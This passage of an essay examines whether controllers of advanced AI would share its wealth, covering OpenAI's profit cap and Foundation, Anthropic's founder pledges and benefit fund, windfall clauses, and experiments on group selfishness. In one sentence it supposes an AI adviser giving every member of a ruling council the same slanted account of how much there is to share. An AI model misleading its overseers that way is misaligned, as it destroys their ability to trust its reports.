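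This holds only if the promise costs the company nothing before it wins. If investors expect to receive less when the company wins, they may put their money elsewhere, leaving the company with fewer chips. The more firmly a promise limits investors' profits, the more it slows the company down. A race could therefore select against enforceable promises to share, but not against unenforceable ones.

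OpenAI's profit cap is the clearest example. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor thinks a stake has a 1 percent chance of growing a thousandfold and will otherwise become worthless. Each dollar invested has an expected return of $10 without the cap but only $1 with it, which isn't worth the risk.

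OpenAI gave up the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025. In *Evolving our structure* (2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services widely available. Investors had also pressed for the change. SoftBank, the Japanese firm leading OpenAI's 2025 fundraising, had announced that its investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

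Altman's argument has some force, because a cap on one company's profits matters less if that company has many successful rivals. But the cap mattered most in the futures where one company won. If a capped OpenAI could pay investors and staff at most $2 trillion in total and went on to earn $100 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $98 trillion. A 26 percent stake, roughly what it held after the restructuring, would entitle it to $26 trillion. The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and the cap never takes effect, but the cap would have been better in the futures that the cheap-sharing argument describes.

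### The OpenAI Foundation

The New York Times called OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, and it had given about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants were only about 0.025 percent of its holdings, but the restructuring was just two months old, and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

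The Foundation's stake is more secure than a promise because the Foundation already owns the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reviewed the restructuring, can go to court if someone misuses a charity's assets. The Foundation also controls the company and can replace its directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so the people best placed to enforce the Foundation's rights might have to act against themselves.

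None of this would necessarily restrain a winner. Shares entitle their owner to part of what a company pays out, but the company can choose to pay nothing. An executive who could use the machines he controlled to defy a court wouldn't even need to keep the company in existence. The stake therefore protects the public much less if someone uses OpenAI's AI to escape the law than if OpenAI becomes immensely rich while still subject to it.

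### Four-fifths of a founder's shares

Scott Alexander's joke about moons relied on Amodei's promise to give away a tenth of his wealth. In January 2026 Amodei announced that he and Anthropic's six other co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of theirs. Fortune (2026) reported that he was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He called the view that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless "cynical and nihilistic", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* (2026).

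Anthropic's share prospectus describes the pledge slightly more narrowly, as 80 percent of the founders' personal shares in the company. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and that the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. The pledge was worth $112 billion at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold stock in November. The founders would keep about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each on average.

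If Anthropic's founders kept the pledge, it would provide far more than cheap sharing requires. The promised shares are about 7.5 percent of the company. If Anthropic somehow earned the $10,000 trillion a year used in the earlier examples and paid it all to shareholders, those shares would bring in $750 trillion a year, or about $94,000 for each person on Earth. The founders could spend nine-tenths of that on other causes and still leave each person with about $9,400 a year.

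The founders can revoke their pledge without breaking any law, and no recipient has a claim on the money. If they did, they would have to face their employees, the public and one another, but a founder who controlled advanced AI might not care what any of these people thought. The history of such pledges isn't very encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI's combination of danger and promise to make its new donors act more urgently.

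There is some evidence that the founders are sincere. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that he and Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charities do the most good, long before either could expect a fortune from AI. But this is Kaplan's own account, given after he became rich. The founders can't be blamed for not handing over their shares yet, because the terms of the sale stop them from selling for up to a year. A better test will come when the restrictions end. If a founder then moves the shares to an independent charity that can't give them back, the pledge will no longer depend on the founder's character.

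The pledge covers the founders' wealth but has almost no effect on their power. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as they hold at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held when the company went public. A founder could therefore give away 98 percent of those shares and keep the same say. Yet Amodei argued in his January essay that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power" (quoted by cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*).

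Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ordinary shareholders might well push the company to take more risks for profit, so limiting their power could protect everyone else. The founders' control is also limited by an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust can therefore check the founders only while the staff support it, and a company with enough capable AI may have few staff.

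### A fund that grows with the company

In October 2026 Anthropic also created the Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund and said its board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. The first 5 percent was worth about $74 billion in late November, according to Canelakes. Together with the founders' pledges, it comes to about 12.5 percent of the company. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic adds up to three for each share they pledge, Canelakes reports. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, put the total that would go to public purposes at roughly 20 percent of the company's shares.

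The fund's share of the company could rise as the company gets richer, which is unusual. In the earlier figures on American donors, gifts grew more slowly than income. If Anthropic measures each 50 percent rise from the previous one, a hundredfold rise in value would trigger eleven additions and bring the fund to 27 percent. The company also mentions paying particular groups of people directly, which fits the cheap-sharing argument better than a donation to a museum would.

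But Anthropic owns the fund outright, and its board can decline to make any of the additions. The company says it chose this structure over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving. That flexibility also means no outsider has an obvious right to demand the money. The company has promised to publish more about the fund's governance, and the details could matter a lot.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must weigh the public good against profit. This lets directors turn down a profitable deal that would hurt the public, which an ordinary company's directors might find difficult, but it doesn't oblige them to share any particular amount. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if directors ignore the public benefit, but the public can't. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* note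 that Anthropic has wide discretion over how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a more formal promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI developer would sign a contract to give away a large part of its profits if they ever reached a share of world output that no company has come near. A developer should find this easy to sign, because it pays nothing unless it becomes richer than any company in history. OpenAI's profit cap worked in a similar way.

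Such a clause might also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores this using the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In an example with invented figures, two teams know each other's capabilities, with µ = 1 and e = 1. The winner's AI is safe only a third of the time, and each team wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of ½ × ⅓, or about 0.17.

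Now suppose both sign a clause that gives a quarter of the prize to causes that the loser values as much as its own winnings. A safe win is worth 0.75 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser. Losing is now less bad, so the teams take fewer risks, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 33 to 48 percent. Each team's expected payoff rises to ½ × 0.48, or 0.24. Even completely selfish teams would be better off signing before the race.

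After the race, the winner can have 0.75 by keeping the promise or 1 by breaking it, and the disaster it wanted to avoid is no longer a threat. If the loser foresees this, it won't expect its quarter, so the clause won't make anyone more careful during the race. The clause benefits both sides only if someone can enforce it.

A windfall clause is a contract, so courts would have to enforce it. Courts already enforce contracts against very large companies, so the clause would be strong protection against a greedy but law-abiding winner, even one with enormous profits. It would offer almost no protection against a controller who had seized power with a loyal army of machines, because a court couldn't enforce it unless its government still had something the controller needed or feared.

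One partial remedy is for a developer to transfer shares to independent charities at each stage of its growth, while courts could still make it do so, instead of promising a fortune at the end. The charities would then have money to spend before anyone won the race, and a say in the company if the shares carried votes. But the developer could have used the same shares to buy chips or hire researchers, so transferring them early would put it at a disadvantage in the race, which promises to share later usually avoid.

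## When the controller is a group

A group might end up controlling advanced AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI belongs to one person, and both have boards, just as governments have cabinets and ruling parties have committees. A group could be safer than one person, because its decent members can outvote a bad one. But groups tend to treat other groups worse than individuals treat one another, a pattern psychologists call the discontinuity effect.

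### Groups in the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or compete. In one version, each player earns 60 credits if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one competes, that player earns 80 and the other earns 20. A player earns 20 more by competing, whatever the other does, but two players who compete each earn 20 less than two who cooperate.

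Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, had 398 students at a British university play a single round of a game. They told some students they were playing against another student. They told others they belonged to a group of about ten, playing against another group, and that a majority vote would decide each group's move. Seventy-four percent of the group members competed, compared with 63 percent of the individuals. A difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. But the students never met or talked to their supposed groups, so real groups may well differ more from individuals.

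*Beyond the Group Mind*, an earlier paper by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), pooled 130 comparisons from 48 experiments and also found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The gap was larger when group members decided jointly, when players could talk freely, and when the two sides' interests conflicted severely. It was smaller when the experimenters made the other side reciprocate both cooperation and competition.

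A controller would face people who couldn't reciprocate, which should widen the gap. But if sharing required almost no sacrifice, the controller's interests would conflict only mildly with everyone else's, which should narrow it.

Power also made players more competitive, whether they were in groups or alone. Among players with extra control over the other side's earnings, 87 percent of group members and 84 percent of individuals competed. Wildschut and Insko's experiment was too small to show whether power narrows the gap between groups and individuals, but individuals with this much power already competed so often that groups had little room to compete more.

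### Fear, greed and loyalty

One explanation for the discontinuity effect is that people trust groups less than individuals, so they compete out of fear, to protect themselves. The other explanations involve greed. Group members may compete because their colleagues support a selfish choice, because nobody can tell who was responsible, or because they feel they owe it to the group. They may also justify their greed as being for their colleagues' sake.

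Fear can't fully explain why groups compete more than individuals. In an experiment by Schopler and others that Wildschut and Insko describe, one side controlled part of the other's earnings, but not the reverse. The powerful side earned 42 if it competed and 33 if it cooperated, so competing gained it 9 and cost the other side 30. Groups of three had nothing to fear in that position, but they still competed more than individuals did. A controller who refused to share would gain far less than 9 for every 30 that others lost.

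Games like this can't by themselves show whether players are selfish or want to harm someone, as Naked Capitalism (2019) points out. The distinction matters here because a selfish group might share once it had little to lose by sharing, while a group that enjoyed winning might not. Wildschut and Insko asked players why they had made their choice. When both sides had equal power, group members rated the wish to earn more than the other side at 4.41 out of 7, compared with 3.45 for individuals. This wish was also stronger among players with more power.

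Joining a group seems to raise *p*, the strength of a positional preference in the earlier algebra. That is worse than ordinary greed, because no amount of growth makes up for it once *p* reaches the weight on others. But the players gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

Loyalty seems to matter too. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes an experiment in which 236 female students each spoke by video with an opponent before choosing whether to compete. Some played for themselves and others in groups of three that would split their earnings equally. The experimenters told half the players that they would meet the people on their own side afterwards to discuss their choices. Among these players, those in groups competed 50 percent of the time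 and individuals 14 percent. When choices stayed private, the figures were 26 and 17 percent, a difference that could be chance.

Anonymity can't explain this result, because the group members had just seen and heard their opponents, and they behaved worse when their colleagues would find out what they had done. They mostly seem to have done what they thought their colleagues wanted. *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, by Pinter, Insko and colleagues, likewise reports that leaders who had to answer to their own group competed more than individuals did.

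In earlier experiments, powerful leaders dividing money with the people they led took less for themselves when they had to explain their decisions. But a leader who answers only to insiders has a reason to treat them well and may have a reason to treat outsiders badly.

Sharing a common fate also makes groups more competitive, according to *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. The staff and investors of an AI company share a common fate because they own the same stock, and each could see a gift to the public as a loss to their friends.

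### Groups that only have to give

In a dictator game the recipient can do nothing, so a group has no reason to compete out of fear. The evidence on whether groups give less than individuals is mixed.

Cason and Mui (1997), in *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game*, had people divide $5 individually and the same amount per member in two-person teams. Individuals gave away 26.1 percent on average and teams gave 27.6 percent. The more generous member tended to determine what the team did.

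Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2007), in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, found the opposite with teams of three. Ninety students at an Austrian university gave away 19 percent of €5 when they first decided alone, 11 percent when they then decided as teams, and 13 percent when they decided alone again. Other students who decided alone all three times gave about the same each time, so practice doesn't explain the fall.

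Luhan and colleagues built each team from one of the least generous students, one of the most generous and one in between. Only about a third of students had given nothing when they decided alone, so nearly every team must have included someone willing to give. Yet 12 of the 30 teams gave nothing, which hardly any would have done if teams had averaged their members' earlier gifts.

In these three-person teams, the most selfish member seemed to have the most influence on what the team gave, but the evidence is weak. The three members' earlier gifts together explained only 8 percent of the variation in what teams gave. Most of the "most selfish" members had probably given nothing, which left few differences among them to compare.

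In 22 of the 30 teams, somebody sent a message arguing for keeping more "for ourselves", though never by saying outright that the team should be selfish. In 11 teams, somebody used fairness as a reason to give less, typically by saying that the recipients wouldn't have given a fair share either. People who would be embarrassed to keep money for themselves apparently feel less guilty about keeping it for their team.

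Luhan and colleagues think the two experiments may have had different results because the teams communicated differently. Cason and Mui sent each team into the hallway to decide face to face, while Luhan's teams typed messages without knowing who their teammates were. People may be ashamed to argue for keeping everything when their teammates can see them. Team size also differed, but other experiments suggest that teams of two and three behave alike.

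Board members usually know one another, which makes them more like Cason and Mui's teams. But they have also worked together for years, so they might admit to greed more readily than two strangers would.

Other research doesn't settle the disagreement. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (2012), a review of 25 years of work on many games, found that groups generally behave more selfishly than individuals. But in *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, groups and individuals gave about the same in dictator games. People who had decided in a group were also more generous afterwards than people who had decided alone, the reverse of what happened in Austria.

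Even the less favourable result wouldn't defeat the cheap-sharing argument. Luhan's teams gave 43 percent less than their members had given alone. If a group controlling $10,000 trillion a year would otherwise have given everyone $12,400, the same reduction would leave each person about $7,100, and a little more growth would make up the difference. The 12 teams that gave nothing are more worrying, because growth doesn't help if the controller places no weight on others. But giving required a real sacrifice from those teams, and some might have given if it hadn't.

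### Seven people instead of one

Seth Herd, who thinks secure power would make most rulers kinder, expects a small, cooperative group to be safer than a single ruler because a truly horrible person would be less likely to have full control. He thinks that if the AI also kept members from gaining by fighting one another, roughly averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk.

Suppose a controlling group has seven members, and each has a 5 percent chance of being ill-disposed, meaning they would refuse to share however little they gave up by doing so. If the members' dispositions are independent, the chance that at least four are ill-disposed is about 0.02 percent, so a majority vote is far safer than a single ruler. But if any one member can block sharing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent.

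| How the group decides | Chance of no sharing if 5% are ill-disposed | If 20% are ill-disposed |
|---|---|---|
| One person rules | 5% | 20% |
| Majority of seven | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Any of the seven can block sharing | 30% | 79% |
| Sharing continues unless all seven vote to stop it | Under 1 in a billion | About 1 in 78,000 |
| One person picks the other six for loyalty | About 5% | About 20% |

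A veto can protect sharing as easily as prevent it. One spiteful member can keep everyone else poor if the group must agree unanimously to start payments, but once payments are running, one decent member can keep them going if only a unanimous vote can stop them. This is a reason to set up the payments before anyone knows who will control the AI.

The low figure for majority voting depends on the members being independent. If one person picks the others for loyalty, they will vote as that person wishes, and the risk returns to about 5 percent. With a one-in-five chance that somebody has packed the group this way, the overall risk is about 1 percent, roughly fifty times the figure for independent members.

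A group doesn't always do what most of its members want, either. Wildschut and colleagues describe a study in which members of three-person groups each made a choice in a prisoner's dilemma before agreeing on a joint one. Groups competed 91 percent of the time when two of the three members had wanted to, but cooperated only 48 percent of the time when two had wanted to cooperate.

Suppose each of three people has a 5 percent chance of wanting to compete, and groups that agree from the start do what they all want. If the majority decided, the group would compete about 0.7 percent of the time. If persuasion worked as it did in that study, the group would compete about 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for one person deciding alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone competitor can warn colleagues that the other side may cheat, which wouldn't make sense if the other side were powerless.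 But the Austrian teams also gave nothing fairly often, even though the recipients could do nothing to them.

Instead of voting, the members could divide the wealth and each use their share as they liked. This would make universal poverty less likely but make it more likely that somebody suffers badly. If six of the seven cared nothing for other people and one had a weight of 0.01, that member would still give everyone about $1,770 a year from a seventh of $10,000 trillion. Other people would get nothing only if all seven members were unwilling to give. But a malicious member would also have a seventh of the wealth to do harm with, and nobody could outvote them. If each member has a 5 percent chance of being ill-disposed, there is a 30 percent chance that the group includes at least one such person, though not all ill-disposed people would want to hurt others.

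### Boards, cabinets and parties

Real committees are seldom as independent as the seven people in the example. The number of members matters less than who appointed them and who can remove them. A chief executive may have a say in who joins the board, and a president or prime minister can often dismiss ministers who disagree. Stalin controlled so many appointments that the Communist Party's committees gave little protection against him.

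Anthropic's seven founders can outvote its other shareholders on most matters. They chose to start a company together, so they are probably more alike in character than seven strangers would be. That similarity raises the chance that all seven are generous, and also the chance that none are. The boards of OpenAI and its Foundation overlapped, so they too were closer to one committee than to two independent ones.

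Members chosen by different people can also lose their independence if they all rely on the same AI for advice, as the nine-member council does in the 80,000 Hours scenario. If the AI gives every member the same slanted account of how much there is to share, a vote among nine honest members is hardly safer than a decision by one of them.

Some protection would remain even in a fairly loyal group. A member might talk to the press, resign or help a rival, and a leader who feared this might behave better. But the leader could buy the other members' loyalty.

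### Whether outsiders would count

A democratic public is much too large for one person to pick its members for loyalty. If a whole country controlled advanced AI and its citizens voted on how to use the wealth, a malicious majority would be very unlikely, and the citizens would almost certainly vote to share it among themselves. It is less clear whether they would share it with foreigners.

Suppose a country of 350 million people controls the $10,000 trillion. Divided equally, that is about $28.6 million a year for each citizen. If they gave 1 percent to the other 7.65 billion people in the world, each citizen would give up $286,000 and each foreigner would get about $13,000. If they gave 0.1 percent, each foreigner would get about $1,300, and each citizen would still have more than 20,000 times as much. The country could sincerely call itself generous because it had abolished poverty at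 home.

Choosing kinder leaders might not solve this. Wildschut and Insko cite research in which people prone to guilt competed less than others when they played as individuals, but more than others when they played for a group whose interests they had in mind. They also cite negotiations in which people who saw themselves as closely connected to others used power more kindly towards another individual but more exploitatively towards another group. Such people may care a great deal about others, but most of all about their colleagues or compatriots.

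Whether a controller thinks of outsiders as individuals or as a group may also matter. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, players competed least when one person faced another, more when a person faced a group, and most when a group faced a group. McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, also found that individuals cooperated more with one another than with groups. So even a sole ruler might be less generous to "the Chinese" or "the Americans" than to one Chinese or American person.

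Groups can also fear people who are no threat to them. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes a game in which players could attack before the other side did. Three-person groups facing a lone individual attacked most often, although the researchers had expected the most attacks from players who faced a group. The groups may have wrongly expected the individual to be frightened and strike first. A small ruling group might make the same mistake about a population it had left with nothing, and decide that keeping them poor was safer.

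Loyalty to a group doesn't always make people treat outsiders worse, because what loyalty requires depends on what the other members approve of. Wildschut and colleagues cite a bargaining study in which having to answer to their own side made individualistic representatives more competitive but more collectivist ones more cooperative. If voters expected their government to pay foreigners an income, a minister who wanted to stop the payments would have to defend that to the voters, though the foreigners would still have no vote.
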